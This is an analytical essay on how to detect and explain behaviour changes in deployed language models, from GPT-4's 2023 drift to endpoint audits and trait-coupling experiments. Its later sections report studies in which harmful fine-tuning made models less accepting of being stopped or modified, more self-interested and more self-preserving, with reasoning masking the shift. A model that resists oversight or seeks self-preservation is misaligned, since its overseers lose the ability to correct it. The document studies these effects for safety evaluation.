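Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, ran the best-known comparison of this kind. They gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, using the default system prompt and a setting that kept random variation low. The results for GPT-4 on seven of the tasks were:

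| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programming problems | Code ran and passed as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Questions needing several searches | Exactly correct | 1.2% | 37.8% |
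| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. On the eighth task, visual puzzles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both improved by about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5's scores often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's. For example, GPT-3.5's score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The study also included a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the opinion questions in June than in March. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation between runs therefore explains at most about a quarter of the difference between the versions.

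The study compared two dated versions of a model that OpenAI offered side by side, and showed that an update had large effects. People often cite it as proof that OpenAI secretly changed a model, but it did not show that either version had itself changed.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that Chen and colleagues had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. The study at first tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, although neither had done any mathematics. The programming test had a similar problem, because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the website that judged the answers could not run code with those marks.

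The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which helps to settle both points. That version tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The June model called almost every number composite, so it was hardly checking whether they were prime. But the March model scored 84%, far above the 50% that guessing would give, so the June model had lost something useful.

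The main change was that GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt asked it to think step by step, but its answers went from an average of 638 characters in March to four in June. Without that request, the March and June versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller gap than with it.

The critics were right about code. With the formatting marks removed, the March version of GPT-4 solved 52% of the 50 problems and the June version solved 70%. This is no evidence of a decline, though 50 problems are too few to establish that GPT-4 had become better at programming.

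A model that ignores instructions is still a worse product for someone who depends on them. When told to answer yes or no inside square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March 2023 but only 0.5% of the time in June, because it kept capitalising the word. This hardly matters to a person reading the answer, but it breaks a program that expects a lower-case "yes". Users who complained that summer that GPT-4 had stopped doing what they asked had a fair point, though the claim that it had become stupid was much more doubtful.

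### How much an unchanged model varies

Newer models also give different answers when a task is repeated. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 decide twice which of 1,131 records belonged in a literature review, using nominally identical procedures. The decisions differed for 94 records, or 8.3%. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, the first run kept 261 and the second kept 262. Someone comparing individual decisions would have seen dozens of changes, even though the model was about as good at finding relevant records in both runs.

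A few repetitions can't measure this variation. If a model passes a task five times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a model that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Chishti and colleagues therefore had too few runs to tell a changed model from an unlucky answer.

Facchini's study has a much larger null test and raises the possibility that even a snapshot can change. GPT-4.1 played an investor who read a start-up's pitch and decided how much money to put in. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The same dated snapshot made 5,400 decisions in September 2025, 5,400 a year later, and 5,400 five weeks after that.

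Founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua got more money than founders from less prestigious universities. Over the year, this advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and five weeks later it was 0.38. The advantage of French names over white American ones went from 0.30 to zero and then to 0.07. Facchini tested nine such effects together and found a larger difference between the two Septembers than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), but detected no difference between the two runs in autumn 2026.

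This is decent evidence that something behind the snapshot's name changed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the weights, since a change in the serving software could have the same effect. The null test was also run only once. For another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the elite universities' advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks. The advantage had moved almost as much within a single run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, and Facchini sensibly treats the later fall as instability.

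*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) makes a bolder claim on weaker evidence. It used a GPT-4o snapshot to judge an AI agent's work and measured how far those judgements shifted the agent's preferences. The shift averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. But a broken test could also produce exactly zero every time, for example if the program had stopped reading the model's answers correctly.

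### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a model's success rate falls from 84% to 80%. To detect the fall, each version has to answer roughly

*n* = 7.85 × *V* / *d*²

prompts, where *d* is the size of the fall and *V* measures how much the results vary by chance. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. If each version gets its own independent prompts, then

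*V* = 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.2944

*n* = 7.85 × 0.2944 / 0.04² ≈ 1,440

So the test needs about 1,440 prompts per version, or 2,880 answers in all.

A user with 20 favourite tasks can't detect a fall from 84% to 80%. On average, the old version would solve 16.8 of them and the new one 16, but chance alone typically produces a difference of two or three tasks between two such samples. With 20 tasks, the user could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 84% to roughly 45%. This is why some changes are obvious within an afternoon and others stay in dispute for months. About 30 questions would have been enough to detect GPT-4's fall on prime numbers.

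Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number needed, because tasks that are easy or hopeless for both no longer add noise. Only the prompts on which one version succeeds and the other fails matter. If *b* is the share that only the old version gets right and *c* the share that only the new one gets right, then *V* = *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)². On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points between March and June 2023, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Taking *b* = 8% and *c* = 4% as a similar case,

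*V* = 0.12 − 0.0016 = 0.1184

*n* = 7.85 × 0.1184 / 0.04² ≈ 580

That is 580 prompts, and both versions answer each one. The saving is smaller if a model often changes its answer from one run to the next.

Repeating 20 prompts 72 times also gives 1,440 answers, but they mainly show how the model does on those 20 prompts. In Facchini's data, the fall in the elite universities' advantage is statistically significant if every decision counts as independent, but not if the analysis accounts for the study's use of only 36 founder names.

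### Comparing answers blind

Coldness and flattery can't be scored against an answer key, so people have to compare answers from the two versions, preferably without knowing which version wrote which. Including some pairs in which both answers come from the same version would show how often the judges find a difference where there is none.

In the study by Kirgis and others, two research assistants rated the same answers for sycophancy, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed much better (0.68) about whether the model had told the user to seek help, which is easier to spot. If people with written definitions differ this much about sycophancy, one user's sincere impression that a model is more sycophantic than last month is weak evidence that it has changed.

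Small preferences also take many votes to detect. If people prefer the old answers 55% of the time, a test needs about 785 votes, not counting ties, for the same 80% chance of detecting it. Surge AI collected roughly that many. Blind tests of single answers miss habits that only appear in long conversations.

### Do two endpoints give the same answers?

The tests so far only find changes in whatever the tester chose to measure. A more general approach is to ask whether two endpoints, meaning two addresses that programs call to reach a model, produce the same distribution of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test, which works like this:

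1. Choose some prompts. In their main experiments they used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from each endpoint, with ordinary random sampling.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by lining them up and counting the positions where they match.
4. Compute the average similarity among answers from the first endpoint, plus the average among answers from the second, minus twice the average between the two. If the endpoints serve the same model, the result should be close to zero.
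5. Mix all the answers to each prompt together, deal them at random into two groups and compute the same number again. Do this many times. If the real number is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the endpoints differ.

For example, if the average similarity is 0.30 within the first group, 0.32 within the second and 0.28 between them, step 4 gives 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.06. You can't interpret this number until step 5 shows how often shuffling produces a value at least as large.

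With ten answers per prompt, the test detected most of the changes the researchers made to open models, such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Its median power was 77.4%. It also usually detected further training, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using the weights Meta had published as the reference. Eleven differed from them. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.)

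A failed test shows that the answers are different, but not whether they are worse. The distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on programming problems. The method also needs a reference to compare with. For an open model, anyone with enough hardware can get one by running the published weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test that needs a local copy, in which the auditor checks how an endpoint's answer ranks among about 100 of the copy's answers. For ChatGPT or Claude, the only reference is an earlier sample from the same service.

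### Audits with token probabilities

Some APIs can report the logarithms of the highest probabilities the model computed for each token, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them for a very cheap test. A program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the program repeats the request, averages the value for each token and compares the averages from two periods.

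In experiments on small open models, this method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Using it to check an endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which suggests that users of those models shouldn't assume the service stays the same just because the name does. The monitoring flagged no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That doesn't contradict Facchini, because the monitoring ended in December 2025 and flagged only large shifts. The providers Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't give details of the suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

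Many endpoints don't allow this test because they don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) got usable log probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but from none of the other closed models it tried.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need access to log probabilities. It uses prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely. Let *δ* be the difference between their log probabilities and *T* the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. When the model picks one of these two tokens, it picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*δ*/*T*)). If a tiny change in the model moves *δ* from 0.01 to −0.01, then at the usual *T* =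 1 this probability stays close to 50%. At *T* = 0.01 it drops from 73% to 27%, which a few dozen requests would reveal. The researchers report that their method is about as sensitive as the best ones that use log probabilities, and 30 times cheaper than existing methods.

Both methods give an early warning, but neither can identify the cause, because new weights, different hardware and a changed system prompt can all shift the probabilities. The methods also test the API, so they would not detect a change to the app alone.

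### An alias with no snapshot

Aliases are the hardest case, because the old version may no longer exist outside the company. In early October 2025, Kirgis and his colleagues ran 14 test conversations with the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. They compared the results with those from mid-August, when Sam Paech, one of the colleagues, had run the same conversations for his own benchmark. GPT-5's behaviour had gone from mostly undesirable to mostly desirable, while the alias for GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times. The GPT-4o alias works as a control, because a change in the simulated user or the grading would probably have affected its results too.

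The alias was supposed to follow whatever model ChatGPT was using, so OpenAI broke no promise when it changed. The retrained GPT-5 Instant, in use by October 3, probably explains the reversal. The researchers conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a model can change this much under the same name. That goes too far, because one of their two aliases barely changed, and tests of dated snapshots are less affected.

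Still, nobody outside OpenAI can go back and query the August version. The same is true of chatgpt-4o-latest, whose lack of a snapshot also weakens Keeman and Keeman's comparison. In such cases, the only substitute is old answers that somebody saved. Model equality testing can use them if there are several answers to each prompt and the settings are known. Ordinary chat histories rarely qualify, because they usually contain one answer to each question, and each answer depends on what the user said earlier.

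## Was the change trained for, or did it come along?

Suppose an old snapshot and a new one behave differently under identical settings, by more than noise would explain. The weights have changed, but users still can't tell whether training rewarded the new behaviour or changed it only as a side effect of changing something else. More prompts won't settle this, because a rewarded trait and a coupled one can produce the same answers. Finding out requires retraining the model or examining its internals.

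In this table, the target is the trait the company set out to change, and the side trait is the one users complain about.

| Test | If training rewarded the side trait | If the traits are coupled | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without one reward signal | The side trait disappears with the signal that favoured it | It disappears only with the signal that trained the target | The developer |
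| Train on the target alone and measure traits nobody scored | The side trait stays as it was | The side trait changes | The developer, or anyone with an open model |
| Compare with a copy trained on matched neutral data | The side trait changes more than in the neutral copy | The same | The developer, or anyone with an open model |
| Vary the dose of target training | The side trait follows the weight on its own reward | The side trait follows the target | The developer, or anyone with an open model |
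| Read the internal direction for each trait | The side trait's direction moves only if training rewards that trait | Both directions move when training aims only at the target | Anyone who has the weights |

Some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models, which is how outside researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. These customers start from the finished model and never see the reward signals used to train it. They can show that two traits are coupled in that model, but this doesn't tell them what happened in a particular update.

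### Removing a reward signal

Only OpenAI could repeat its April 2025 update without the thumbs signal to see whether the flattery went away, because nobody else has the data or the other signals. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a much smaller ablation on an open model, SmolLM3-3B. The full reward had three terms: an information term for answers that turn out more common than expected, a prediction term for forecasting other answers, and a correctness term. Under the default prompt, the information term alone raised the sycophancy score by 0.24, but the information and prediction terms together lowered it by 0.19.

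The prediction term alone also lowered sycophancy almost as much as the full reward did, even though that term doesn't depend on the model's answer. The paper can't explain this. Coupling is one possible explanation. Another is that one of the prompts promised a reward for answers that were more common than expected.

An ablation can show which training signal caused a change without showing how. Suppose a signal rewards a supportive tone, and supportiveness is coupled to factual errors. If the company removes the signal, the errors also disappear, even though the signal never rewarded them directly. A more precise test keeps the signal but adjusts the scores so that answers with and without the side trait get the same average score on each task. If the side trait still increases, direct reward for that trait can't be the cause.

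Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained a very small open model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. In some runs, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The other runs had no hints.

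The reward rule was the same in every run, but agreeing with the hint increased the expected reward in only some of them. If the hint is right half the time, a model that can only guess among four options earns the reward 50% of the time by following the hint and about 17% of the time by picking another option. If the hint is right a quarter of the time, both choices earn the reward 25% of the time.

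After training, the researchers tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 25% or 10% of the time, or with no hints. Agreement therefore rose only where it had earned higher scores. Under the definition of coupling used here, this counts as something training rewarded, even though nobody had decided to score agreement.

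Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and track it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the answers, the change in its average level *T* during one training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The trait increases when the answers that show it become more likely. In the hint experiment, the sum of these estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change.

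The equation is an identity, so it holds for rewarded and coupled traits alike. To separate them, one can put the score *r* in place of *ω*. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analysed, where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, a small push changes the trait by

Δ*T* ≈ β × Cov(*r*, *s*)

with the covariance taken among answers to the same prompt. If that covariance is about zero and the trait rises anyway, coupling becomes the leading candidate. A company that has stored its training answers and their scores could check this without retraining anything. It would only need a way to grade the answers for the trait.

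### Training one trait and measuring the others

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of what happens to traits that training doesn't target. They used three open models and a list of 24 traits, including sycophancy, agreeableness and caring about the user. Each run targeted one trait, either by training the model on 50 example answers that showed it or by reinforcement learning with that trait's score as the only reward. They then scored each trained model on all 24 traits.

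The other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target, and they moved further when the target did. Some of the links were strange: models trained on examples to claim sentience also became more inclined to preserve themselves. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to help with harmful requests and lowered both agreeableness and care for the user. Of all the results in these experiments, this comes closest to a model turning cold as a side effect.

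However, much of the change had little to do with the target trait. Hunter and colleagues also trained copies on examples meant to bring out no trait, and these copies changed too. Qwen3.5-9B became more likely to claim sentience, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Neutral training shifted that last trait about a third as far as training aimed at some other trait did on average. Across the 24 traits, the model's general drift correlated closely (0.88) with the difference between it and its base model, the version from before the developer trained it to be an assistant.

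An update could make a chatbot colder simply because more training undoes some of the earlier training, even if coldness has no special link to what the update was training for.

Each run happened only once, and natural answers never show just one trait, so the examples may have contained some of the side effects. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model fine-tuned on Spanish answers in capital letters learned both habits. When the training prompt said that the model always responds in Spanish, the model later used mostly capitals without the Spanish. Naming the capitals instead had the opposite effect. Researchers who suspect that their examples taught a side trait could name it in the training prompt and see whether it still appears. If it disappears, that wouldn't prove the examples taught it, because prompts of this kind also reduce emergent misalignment.

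### Choosing a control

A model that gets no further training is a poor control, since almost any training changes something. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on data with no intended preference for any animal, and the probability that they named a particular animal still changed. The more likely an animal was at the start, the more its probability fluctuated. If the same holds for manner, a chatbot's most characteristic habits may fluctuate most. The right control is a copy that gets the same amount of training on similar but neutral material.

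Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, used even closer controls. They trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone changed neither behaviour much. When the researchers then trained the models only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to let their friendships drift, whereas models that had not been trained on the documents did not.

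They also trained the prepared models on similar behaviours that the documents didn't mention, such as explaining science like a teacher. Across three characters, the unwanted behaviour then appeared in 0% to 10% of answers from Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the behaviour that the documents did mention. The unwanted behaviour therefore didn't appear just because the models were trained further. A company could try several harmless updates, find no problem, and then trigger the coupled behaviour with the next one.

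Such a coupling may be very hard to trace. In another experiment, one set of documents linked the duck style to discouraging friendships, and another linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. Training on the duck style then produced whisky recommendations too, although no document described both behaviours.

### Kaplan's dose tests

In October 2026 Kaplan, who teaches computer science at Stanford, combined matched controls, varying amounts of harmful training data and internal readings in one study. He used Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. He trained each version on 6,000 medical questions and answers, changing only the share of subtly harmful answers, from none to all. The version trained on correct advice was the control.

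He then tested the models on three batteries of questions:

- **Self-interest:** 30 questions, each in six wordings, on whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require.
- **Oversight:** 30 questions, also in six wordings, on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- **Harmful requests:** 35 questions on whether it refuses clearly harmful requests.

Medical advice is unrelated to how much computing power an AI should have, so a change in self-interest counts as coupling here. Two samples from the same unchanged version differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. With reasoning on, the self-interest battery could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in Qwen. Where the answers varied more, the shift had to be 6.5 to 11 points, and on the harmful-request battery it had to be 11 to 23.

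The shifts were confined to certain dimensions. In a preliminary run on seven of them, the fully harmful version scored only 2.6 points below the control overall, which was within the noise. Its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points, and its acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second figure was borderline. A company that watched only an overall safety score would have missed the drop in the self-interest score. Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiments, because effects chosen for their size tend to shrink on retesting. The self-interest score then fell by about 12 points.

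The table shows how much less often than the control each version gave the aligned answer on self-interest, in percentage points. The last row gives an internal reading for power-seeking, as a share of the shift at 100% harmful.

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
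| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed little affected by the harmful training until harmful examples made up nearly all of the data. But the internal readings, and the answers once Kaplan switched reasoning off, showed that it had changed earlier. When 75% of the data was harmful, the same weights looked almost normal with reasoning on but were 30 points worse with it off. The harmful medical advice followed the same pattern, appearing in 2% of answers to new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

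A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to hide part of the drop, though that result is less certain. The model didn't appear to be deliberately concealing misaligned intentions, since under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

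One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Another is that reasoning can restore the effect of the original safety training. The effect of the dots fits the first explanation better, but Kaplan hasn't yet tested it by training on examples that include reasoning.

The control mattered just as much for the internal readings. Training on correct advice shifted Qwen's reading for power-seeking, and making the advice harmful increased that shift by only about half. Yet the version trained on correct advice gave self-interested answers no more often than the original. Someone who compared only the internal readings of those two models would have reported that harmless training caused a large shift towards power-seeking.

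Training on correct advice did have side effects on behaviour. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off, though Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and the set of test questions is small. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen trained on correct advice ran out of room before answering, at least once, on 30% of the questions, which the original almost never did. A user who got no answer might well have called the model lazy.

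Kaplan used two small models, with a single training run for most doses and no reinforcement learning, and didn't test any provider's update. The study therefore shows how to look for a coupled shift and how easily one can stay hidden, but not how common such shifts are in products.

### When a new setting exposes an old change

Kaplan's results mean that the settings explanation and coupling can both be true of the same complaint. These are the approximate shares of aligned answers on self-interest from two versions of Qwen:

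| Training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice only | 97% | 88% |
| 75% harmful advice | 95% | 57% |

Suppose a company unknowingly ships the version in the bottom row with reasoning on, then switches reasoning off months later to save money. Its users see a fall from 95% to 57%. They would be right to blame the setting, and the company could reverse the fall by switching reasoning back on. But the other version falls only about 9 points when reasoning is switched off, so most of the fall users see comes from training that happened long before anyone complained.

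A system prompt can have a similar effect. Hahm and colleagues instructed the models trained on documents about the invented characters to show one of the two behaviours. The other behaviour then appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, but never in answers from models that hadn't been trained on those documents.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. Less thinking can make answers worse even without coupled traits. The lower effort could in principle also have exposed an older shift in the weights, though there is no evidence that it did. Testing for such a shift would require comparing the old and new snapshots at both effort levels, because a comparison only at high effort could miss it.

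### Six explanations and two observations

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a test result should change the probability of each explanation. This example, which uses invented numbers, starts with six explanations: coupling, a new reward signal, settings or serving faults, routing, changed users, and attachment to a persona. We assume they are mutually exclusive and give each a starting probability of 1/6.

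The first observation is a shift between two snapshots under identical settings. Let its probability be 0.9 under coupling and under reward, and 0.05 under each of the other four, where it would have to be a fluke or a hidden difference in the set-up. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so coupling now has a probability of

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 4 × 0.05) = 0.45

and so does reward. The others have 0.025 each.

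Next, a tester finds a shift in a trait that no reward scored. Let this have a probability of 0.8 under coupling, 0.1 under reward and 0.3 under each of the rest. Then coupling rises to

(0.45 × 0.8) / (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.435 ≈ 0.83

| Explanation | At the start | After the snapshot test | After the shift in an unscored trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
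| New reward signal | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Each of the other four | 0.17 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

The snapshot test nearly eliminates four explanations but doesn't distinguish between the other two, coupling and reward. The observation about the unscored trait is eight times as likely under coupling as under reward, so it favors coupling.

The calculation assumes that the two observations are independent given the explanation, which would be false if both came from the same faulty test. It also assumes that only one explanation is true, so anyone applying it to the reasoning example above would have to add "coupling and a changed setting" as a separate explanation.

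### Rewards that nobody knew about

The 0.1 is the most doubtful figure. It depends on the tester knowing that no reward scored the trait, but often the tester knows only that nobody meant to score it. Reward models learn from people's choices, so no designer writes down everything that raises a score. If the designers merely didn't intend to reward the trait, its probability under the reward explanation might be 0.5. The probability of coupling is then about 0.59 and that of reward 0.37, which doesn't settle the question.

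*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that agreement with the user will inevitably become such a hidden reward, and that no amount of preference data can prevent it. This claim seems too strong, because correcting the user scored higher on most questions in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. But the argument is a good reason not to accept a company's list of intended rewards as evidence of what training favoured.

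The goblins in OpenAI's models are the best documented case of a hidden reward. The score comparison that exposed the reward was in effect the covariance check, and its result supported reward as the explanation.

An ablation could have been misleading in this case. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and the example answers it was trained on contained many mentions of the creatures. If OpenAI had retrained the model without the Nerdy reward but kept those examples, the habit would probably have persisted and looked like a coupled trait. OpenAI says it removed the reward and also filtered the training data.

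A score comparison only covers traits that somebody has thought to measure. OpenAI began checking GPT-5.1's verbal habits because users had complained that the model was overfamiliar. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had come across a few instances and asked for the words to be added.
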